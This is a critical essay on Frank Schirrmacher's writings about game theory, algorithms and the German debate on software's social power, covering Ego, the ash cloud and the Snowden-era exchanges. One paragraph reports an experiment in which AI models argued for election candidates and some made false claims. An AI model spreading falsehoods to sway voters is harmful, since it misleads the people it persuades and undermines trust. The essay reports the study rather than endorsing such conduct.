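The book opens in American bunkers in the 1950s, where soldiers watching radar screens for Soviet bombers kept nodding off. The RAND Corporation, a think tank that worked for the air force, sent scientists to study them. As Schirrmacher tells it, the cure was to teach the men to see the screen as a poker opponent who would do anything to trick them. Economists and mathematicians then turned this suspicion into a general rule that computers could calculate with: a rational person pursues only his own advantage. After the Cold War, the same models moved into automated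 trading and from there into work, shopping and friendship, where bonuses, virtual medals and "likes" now reward people for everything. People surrounded by systems that treat them as egoists start to behave that way, and in the English edition Schirrmacher (2015) writes that the models "make individuals into the persons they describe".

Schirrmacher grants that the model of self-interest worked better than the ideologies of collective duty in whose name people murdered one another in the twentieth century.

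His favourite example is the prisoner's dilemma. The police hold two accomplices in separate cells and offer each a deal. If both stay silent, each serves one year. If only one betrays the other, the traitor goes free and the other serves ten years. If both betray, each serves five. A prisoner who cares only about his own sentence will betray his accomplice, because he then serves zero years instead of one if the accomplice stays silent, and five instead of ten if the accomplice betrays him. Both reason this way, so each serves five years when they could have served one.

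Some of the history in *Ego* is shaky. Schirrmacher says game theory was invented in the Cold War, but its founding book, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, came out in 1944. The prisoner's dilemma does come from RAND, where Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised it in 1950 and tried a version on two colleagues, the economist Armen Alchian and the mathematician John Williams. Both players cooperated in 60 of 100 rounds. Even an egoist can gain by cooperating when the game is repeated, so this doesn't show that they were kind, but the theory had hardly trained them to betray each other.

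### What economists objected to

Schirrmacher's more serious mistake is his claim that human behaviour can be translated into mathematics only on the premise that everyone acts out of self-interest. Game theory requires players to have consistent preferences, but not selfish ones. Friedrich Breyer, an economist at Konstanz, made this point in *Wozu der Homo Oeconomicus gut ist*, replying to his colleague Dennis Snower, who had brought much the same charge against the economics profession as Schirrmacher. According to Breyer, selfishness and a purely material outlook are not essential to the standard model, and the goods that people want include piano concerts and poems.

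The prisoner's dilemma shows how easy it is to include concern for others. Suppose each prisoner wants to keep this total as low as possible:

own years + *a* × the other's years

With *a* = 0 we have the egoist again. If *a* is one half, a prisoner minds the other's year in jail half as much as her own. If she expects the other to stay silent, silence means 1 + ½ = 1.5 weighted years in jail and betrayal means 0 + 5 = 5, so she stays silent. If she expects betrayal, silence means 10 and betrayal means 5 + 2.5 = 7.5, so she betrays. Her choice therefore depends on what she expects the other prisoner to do.

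A few weeks after *Ego* appeared, Ariel Rubinstein, a leading game theorist, wrote in Schirrmacher's own feuilleton, in the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung (2013), that game theory is a collection of fables and does not study how people behave. After almost forty years in the field, he was still looking for one application in his daily life. He described a game in which a tyrant hides in one of four castles and a pursuer may attack only one. In theory, the pursuer has a 25 per cent chance of finding him. When students play, the chance is about 30 per cent, because too many on both sides choose the same castle. If Rubinstein is right, *Ego* greatly overstates the power of game theory.

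Schirrmacher had a good answer to both men. He concedes in *Ego* that many economists have rejected the assumptions behind economic man, and that the clever ones always called him a mere assumption. Schirrmacher says the problem begins when machines run on these simplified models, not with the models themselves. A box beside Rubinstein's article in the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung, signed "schi." and apparently by Schirrmacher, makes the same point about the euro crisis. It says that in financial markets such models can produce what they describe, whether or not they are true, if enough traders act on them.

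The arithmetic above supports him here. The prisoner with *a* = ½ is fairly decent, but she will betray the other prisoner if somebody convinces her that the other is an egoist. Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross showed something like this in 2004. They had students play a prisoner's dilemma for money, calling it either the "Community Game" or the "Wall Street Game". At first, about two thirds cooperated in the "Community Game" and about a third in the "Wall Street Game". Advisers in the students' halls of residence had tried to forecast who would cooperate, but their forecasts were useless. The name thus steered students whose choices the advisers could not predict. In 2012 Tore Ellingsen and colleagues found that the effect of a name vanished when the second player already knew the first player's move. The name had apparently changed what people expected of each other, but not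 what they wanted.

*Ego* itself contains even better evidence, although Schirrmacher uses it for another purpose. He cites nurseries that fined parents for collecting their children late as an example of how economists reduce life to anecdotes about self-interest. The original experiment, which Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini ran in Haifa, involved no computers. The fine roughly doubled the number of late parents, and the number stayed high after the nurseries abolished the fine. Parents whom the nurseries had treated as customers kept behaving like customers, and I know of no result that fits his thesis more closely.

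Some economists have since accepted parts of the argument. According to a getAbstract summary, Jonathan Aldred believes that the general population has absorbed game theory's assumption that people are selfish, and now dismisses altruism as irrational. The evidence that exposure to the theory alone has this effect is mixed. Economics students betray more often than others in the prisoner's dilemma, but selfish people may be more likely to study economics. Daniele Girardi and colleagues followed American students through a semester of microeconomics and found little change in how selfish the students were or thought others were.

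The argument is weakest where it moves from game theory to everyday software. Advertising auctions and trading programs treat participants as self-interested, but Amazon's recommendation program doesn't. It shows someone who buys a book on charitable giving another book on the subject. Rubinstein's castle example also shows that publishing a forecast can make it wrong, since a tyrant who reads in the newspaper which castle most pursuers attack will hide in another one.

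### How much steering researchers have measured

Experiments now commonly use a comparison group like the one in the film example, and their results vary with what the software does. In a study published in 2025, Naijia Liu and colleagues built a video site resembling YouTube and gave some of their nearly 9,000 participants politically slanted recommendations. They found no consistent effect on people's opinions about policy, but they tested only short exposure, while Schirrmacher was worried about years of it.

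In a longer test, Germain Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned almost 5,000 American users of X, formerly Twitter, to either a chronological feed or one chosen and ranked by an algorithm for seven weeks in 2023 (*The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm*, 2026). Users who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect in the other direction, apparently because the algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them afterwards. A study that only compared people before and after they turned the algorithm off would therefore miss the steering.

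Conversation can shift people's views further. Before the 2024 American election, Hause Lin and colleagues had voters talk to an AI model instructed to argue for one of the candidates. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–AI Dialogues* (2025), they report that a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by about 10 points. These are changes in what people told researchers, and a shift of a few points will rarely change a vote.

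The models persuaded voters by open argument, and they became much less persuasive when the researchers forbade them to use facts and evidence. This is close to the opposite of what Bargh feared in 2009. By Pinker's definition, the voters exercised free will, because they changed their minds in response to information. However, some of that information was false, and in all three countries the models that argued for right-wing candidates made more false claims than the others.

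## How he shaped the German debate on algorithms

Schirrmacher's most practical proposal in the Edge talk was that newspapers should review software as they review books. His own newspaper, the FAZ, had published many reviews of books about science and technology, but he said the texts that "write our life today" were programs, which critics had ignored. Shakespeare and Kafka had translated society into literature, he argued, and somebody now had to do the same for what happens inside software. He saw Google's secrecy as one obstacle. Another was Germany's lack of intellectuals who thought in terms of computing, which he blamed on an old arrogance towards technology.

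The idea of such reviews appearing next to those of a new John Cheever biography alarmed Annalena McAfee. She had always thought it one of the pleasures of civilisation not to have to know how things work. She knew that her fridge used compressed gas and electricity to keep the milk cold, and she had no wish to know more. She had once spent time learning MS-DOS and HTML, which were of little use to her by 2009.

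That is a good reason not to make everybody learn programming. But a fridge's owner notices when the milk goes sour, whereas hardly anyone notices a page that a search engine ranks four-hundredth. McAfee can also ignore how her fridge works because engineers and safety inspectors check it. Schirrmacher was asking for experts who could do the same for algorithms and also write for a newspaper.

Two years later, the FAZ's Sunday edition came close to what he had in mind. The Chaos Computer Club, an association of German hackers, had obtained spyware that police had installed on suspects' computers to listen to internet calls. In 2008 the Federal Constitutional Court had ruled that such programs must be limited to calls and messages in progress. The club found that this one could also take screenshots and load further programs, and that strangers could have taken control of it. On 9 October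 2011 the Sunday paper printed several pages of the program's code, and Frank Rieger, a club spokesman, explained what it did.

Few readers could follow the code, just as few could follow the genome letters of 2000. Rieger's explanation was the actual review, and readers only had to compare what the program could do with what the court allowed. Bavaria's interior minister soon confirmed that the state's police had used the software. This answers McAfee fairly well, but it worked only because the club had a copy of the program, and nobody outside Google could have done the same for its search engine.

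### The ash cloud

Schirrmacher found an example beyond shopping and reading in April 2010, when ash from the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull drifted towards Europe and the authorities closed much of the continent's airspace for nearly a week. The German Aerospace Center, DLR (2014), counts about 5,000 flights on 17 April, when a normal day can have more than 30,000. Schirrmacher objected in the FAZ that the cloud paralysing air traffic was "not composed of ash and dust but of numbers crunched in a computer", as quoted in The Week's *Europe*.

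A British computer centre had simulated where the ash would drift, and once the simulation showed a danger, safety rules in most countries required the authorities to close the airspace. Schirrmacher argued that pilots, airlines and ministers could then only watch, because the chain of decisions left no room for experience or common sense. In *Reclaim Autonomy*, Jakob Augstein (2017) retells Schirrmacher's essay at length and adds that the officials, though human, had to act like algorithms. The essay goes further than *Payback*, in which people defer to software because it is convenient. The stranded passengers had to accept the result of a simulation they had never consulted.

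Schirrmacher had a point about the evidence. According to DLR, the forecasts were fairly coarse and gave new values only every six hours. DLR (2011) reports that the ash measured over Germany and the Netherlands on 19 April was below 0.2 milligrams per cubic metre, about a tenth of the limit that regulators then introduced. By that standard, closing German airspace was unnecessary that day, although this measurement doesn't cover the first days or the air closer to Iceland.

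Volcanic ash is a real danger to aircraft. In 1982 a British Airways jumbo jet flew into ash over Java at night and lost all four engines, which the crew restarted after gliding for several minutes. They could not see the ash, and weather radar does not show it. Experience and intuition are of little use against something pilots can't detect. The disruption in 2010 came mostly from a rule that treated any amount of ash as too much. After six days regulators replaced the rule with a limit and reopened the airspace, and they kept using simulations to find where the ash exceeded the limit. Schirrmacher was therefore right that officials had no discretion, but they had lost it to a rule written by people, not to the computer.

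Brockman put the question to his own circle in *The Ash Cloud*. One contributor explained the officials' caution without mentioning computers. An official who allows flights and is unlucky will lose his career, while one who grounds planes for too long will probably lose nothing. Schirrmacher later described the same incentive for doctors who follow the computer's recommendation. The contributor suggested giving such decisions to groups of experts, so that no single person has to fear the blame. Another thought everyone should be applauding, since nobody had died. A third pointed out that nobody closes the sky for thunderstorms, because planes carry radar and can fly around them. If planes also carried ash sensors, this contributor argued, the simulations would be needed only for planning. That proposal answers Schirrmacher's complaint better than his own appeal to common sense does, because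 it gives people measurements to check the computer against.

Scholars still discuss the case, but they do not always cite Schirrmacher. *Towards Reflexive Digital Data Analysis*, by van Es, López Coombs and Boeschoten, cites David Gelernter for the criticism of blind trust in the simulations, which he had made in the FAZ that same month. Schirrmacher often influenced the debate this way, by publishing other people who made the argument.

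### Hackers and sceptics in the feuilleton

In early 2010 a German blogger asked, half in jest, whether the FAZ was becoming the central organ of the nerds. The post, which Edge reprinted as *The Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* (2010), names Schirrmacher as the driving force. It mentions his 23 January editorial calling for more "digital intelligence", an article by Rieger, and the arrival of the bloggers Michael Seemann and Don Alphonso on the paper's website. The blogger also complained that the old contempt for online culture kept appearing elsewhere in the paper.

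That January the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung printed a selection from 121 answers to Brockman's question of how the internet was changing the way people think. In April it ran a dialogue between Clay Shirky, an American writer optimistic about social media, and Evgeny Morozov, who was skeptical of it. They argued over whether Twitter and Facebook had helped the Iranian protesters of 2009 or helped the police find them.

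Many of these authors did not share Schirrmacher's views. Seemann believed people had already lost control over their data for good and should get used to it. Yvonne Hofstetter, who ran a company that built software for analysing large amounts of data, was closer to Schirrmacher and warned about such systems. The sociologist Armin Nassehi thought much of the alarm rested on a poor understanding of history.

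Nassehi argued in *Wer hat die privaten Daten verraten?* (2014) that critics of big data wanted to save a kind of privacy that had never existed. Modern states have collected data about their populations since the eighteenth century. When Germany founded its imperial statistical office in 1872, it treated the figures as a state secret because it knew they were a means of governing. Doctors, teachers and judges then used this knowledge to teach people what a sensible life looked like, including a long education, a career and a family. On this view, the independent private person everyone now wanted to protect was partly a product of surveillance. Nassehi suggested that people might have to get used to the internet as an extension of themselves, much as earlier generations got used to experts.

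If Nassehi is right, Schirrmacher's claim that people used to decide for themselves what mattered needs a large correction. But Nassehi concedes that the old statisticians were interested in the average person, whereas the new systems are used to draw conclusions about individuals, such as whether someone is creditworthy or insurable. He treats this as a refinement of an old practice, though it is a considerable change for a loan applicant, because a bank cannot turn anyone down based on a national average alone.

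### Technological totalitarianism

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the American intelligence service NSA, revealed how much of the world's communications the agency was collecting, partly through the large internet companies. Schirrmacher saw in this what he had described in *Ego*. In a passage that Augstein quotes, he wrote that military and economic life had merged. Private companies, he argued, could now produce data with military precision, and intelligence services could exploit that data by commercial standards of efficiency and risk. In March 2014 he published an essay about the fitness bracelet of Neelie Kroes, the European commissioner for digital policy. He also wanted Europe to build its own network systems, outside the control of the large American companies.

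A month before the essay on the bracelet, Martin Schulz, a Social Democrat and then president of the European Parliament, had warned in the FAZ of "technological totalitarianism". He feared that companies and states would together know enough about people to determine their behaviour. He compared the situation to early industrial capitalism, which the labour movement had helped to tame. Politicians, writers and executives replied over the next few months.

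In *Rules for the digital world*, Hans Magnus Enzensberger (2014), then in his eighties and one of Germany's best-known poets, advised people who "aren't nerds, hackers or cryptographers" to defend themselves, beginning by throwing away their mobile phones. Christian Lindner, the leader of the liberal FDP, called the advice elegant, naive and a satire. In *LINDNER-Gastbeitrag für die „Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung“* (Lindner, 2014), he compared it to the case of a Social Democratic state justice minister who had looked into online banking and announced that he no longer used it. The comparison is a fair criticism, because a justice minister, unlike a poet who can opt out, is supposed to help make the rules for everyone else.

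Katrin Göring-Eckardt of the Greens answered Schulz by asking whether there wasn't always something in people so unpredictable that even the most complex algorithm would reach its limits. If there is, algorithms could still steer people, because steering does not depend on prediction.

Mathias Döpfner, the head of the publishing group Axel Springer, wrote that he was afraid of Google, and Jaron Lanier followed with suggestions for restraining the company. Döpfner admitted that he had a business interest. Springer competed with Google for advertising and relied on it for readers, and German publishers had recently lobbied for a law to make search engines pay for excerpts from their articles. The FAZ had similar interests as a newspaper and was losing advertisers to Google, so it was not a neutral host for the debate, though Döpfner may still have been right about Google's power.

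Schirrmacher died in June 2014, while the debate was still going on. *Technologischer Totalitarismus*, a collection of contributions to it, came out under his name the following year (Schirrmacher, 2015).

The exchange is the best evidence that he framed the debate. Leading politicians from three parties were discussing software in a culture section, as a question of human freedom rather than of broadband or jobs. Snowden deserves much of the credit, because his revelations would have started a German debate about data in any case. Schirrmacher gave that debate a place and a vocabulary, but the vocabulary did not spread very far. Schulz, who ran for chancellor in 2017, complained in his foreword to *Reclaim Autonomy* that too many people in the campaign had treated digitalisation mainly as a matter of infrastructure.

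### Who had said it before

Andrian Kreye, who edited the feuilleton of the rival Süddeutsche Zeitung, reviewed *Payback* on 18 November 2009. He judged that it brought the digital debate up to date but did not advance it. He wrote that Schirrmacher met people like Dyson, Lanier and Gelernter as an equal, not as an outsider. Two months later, Kreye, Schirrmacher and Gelernter discussed the informavore at a conference in Munich, according to Edge.

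Kreye was right about the ideas. Schirrmacher had taken most of them, including the informavore and digital Taylorism, from other people, and Nicholas Carr had already asked in 2008 whether Google was making people stupid. But bringing a debate up to date has some value where it has hardly begun, and Schirrmacher had complained in the talk that conversations about technology and thought were not really taking place in Germany.

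Kathrin Passig, a writer who also programs, made a broader criticism. In *Standardsituationen der Technologiekritik*, she collected people's stock reactions to every new technology, including the question of whether it ruins the mind. She then turned to *Algorithmenkritik* (algorithm criticism), the German genre of essays on the social power of software that became prominent around 2010. In *50 Jahre Black Box* (Merkur, 2017), she objected to the loose use of the word "algorithm". She argued that the essayists could have said "software", but that this word sounds dated and much less sinister.

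Passig included herself among the offenders. In 2012 she had repeated a newspaper report that even the developers of Netflix's recommendations no longer understood their own program. She later asked Chris Volinsky, one of those developers, whether the newspaper had quoted him correctly. He confirmed the quote and explained that the final version combined more than 800 models, which nobody could fully comprehend. The claim was accurate, but Passig now wondered what "fully" meant, since nobody fully understands a modern processor or a general anaesthetic either, and people use both.

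Incomprehensible programs were also nothing new. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT who had fled Berlin as a child, gave them a chapter in *Computer Power and Human Reason* in 1976. Teams cobble large systems together over many years, he wrote, and most of the original programmers have left by the time the systems are in use. Computers then influence or even make decisions by criteria that nobody knows. These criteria also become hard to change, because anyone who alters a system without understanding it may bring it to a halt, so the systems can only grow. Passig traces the idea back further, through Marvin Minsky in 1967 to Norbert Wiener in 1960. Wiener thought people could in principle understand such machines but might take so long that their criticism came too late.

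Passig aimed this history at critics who in 2017 blamed machine learning for a loss of understanding that was fifty years old. She considered the criticism of 2010 to 2012 different, and she says of Schirrmacher mainly that he disagreed with the grounding of the planes. Still, the history makes Schirrmacher look less original. In Augstein's retelling, the ash essay leads to the thought that computers now calculate things the best mathematicians can't check, so that insight becomes a "spectator sport" and a new authoritarianism follows. The mathematician Steven Strogatz had said this on Edge in 2006, in almost the same words, and Weizenbaum had made essentially the same point thirty years before Strogatz. The idea had also appeared outside specialist books. In 1987, Der Spiegel printed a long argument between Weizenbaum and another computer scientist, in which the interviewer described programs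 that their own programmers could no longer understand.

Some of Schirrmacher's German contemporaries also raised concerns about algorithms. Miriam Meckel, a professor of communication, regretted the lack of chance and unpredictability in Amazon's and iTunes' recommendations. In *Die stille Revolution*, Bunz compared algorithms with nineteenth-century machines, as Schirrmacher had, but she was interested in how algorithms affected the working day of the middle class.

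Passig's most useful disagreement with Schirrmacher is about remedies. He had said that people would never understand in detail how Google works without access to its code. She points out that programmers test software without looking at its code even when they have it, because they often find more errors that way. Buyers do the same when they test-drive a used car. Aircraft carry several control systems written by separate teams, and if one system's output differs from that of the other two, the aircraft uses the majority result. She also explains where such precautions are missing. Passengers can avoid an airline whose planes crash, but prisoners cannot choose which software estimates their risk of reoffending, and Germans have only one Schufa, the agency that rates their credit.

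Outsiders can review even secret software, up to a point. Before the German election of 2017, the organisation AlgorithmWatch had more than 4,000 volunteers install a program that searched Google for the same politicians and parties at the same times. The volunteers got largely the same results. Schirrmacher had asked for this sort of review, although it found much less personal tailoring than the essayists of 2010 had feared.

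Schirrmacher's main contribution was to bring an argument that computer scientists had been having since 1960 into the culture section of a conservative newspaper. He let hackers write there and got politicians to answer. He contributed less to theory. His best original contribution was the ash essay, which showed how a forecast and a rule can together leave nobody making a decision, though he put too much of the blame on the forecast rather than the rule.

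### After 2014

In October 2014 Lanier received the Peace Prize of the German Book Trade, one of the country's most prominent cultural awards, and Schulz gave the speech in his honour. *Friedenspreis 2014 Reden* (Friedenspreis des Deutschen Buchhandels, 2014) includes the question of whether human beings are about to abolish themselves and give up the values that mattered to them. This was Schirrmacher's subject, and both Lanier and Schulz had written for him. But Lanier had been making such arguments since before *Payback*, so the award shows that the subject was well established without showing that Schirrmacher was responsible.

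The link is much clearer in the autumn of 2016, when the Rudolf Augstein Foundation held a one-day conference in his memory. The friends and colleagues who attended included Schulz, Morozov, the former interior minister Gerhart Baum, and Constanze Kurz of the Chaos Computer Club. *Reclaim Autonomy* grew out of the meeting, with essays by Hofstetter and by the American economist Shoshana Zuboff, who had also written for Schirrmacher in 2014. In his foreword, Augstein calls Schirrmacher's feuilleton the workbench for the criticism of digital modernity. He considers its defence of human autonomy a left-wing project, though Schirrmacher was not on the left himself. Schulz praises him as one of the first people in Germany and Europe to think publicly about the consequences of digitalisation. Both were speaking as friends honouring him after his death, and "one of the first" is generous given Weizenbaum's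 earlier warnings.

Augstein also quotes a charter of digital rights that Heiko Maas published in the weekly Die Zeit as justice minister. Under its fourth article, no human being may become the object of an algorithm. Maas wanted an inspection agency for algorithms, like the one that checks German cars, and a ban on decisions made by algorithms alone that disadvantage a person. The agency sounds like Schirrmacher's software reviews with legal powers, but Augstein does not show that Maas got the idea from him. The idea of a ban is older, since a European directive of 1995 already gave people the right, with exceptions, not to be subject to important decisions based solely on automated processing.

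Less of his legacy remained at the FAZ itself. *Schirrmacher's Heritage*, published by Edge as a review of the book, found it "very conspicuously diminished" in the feuilleton he had run.
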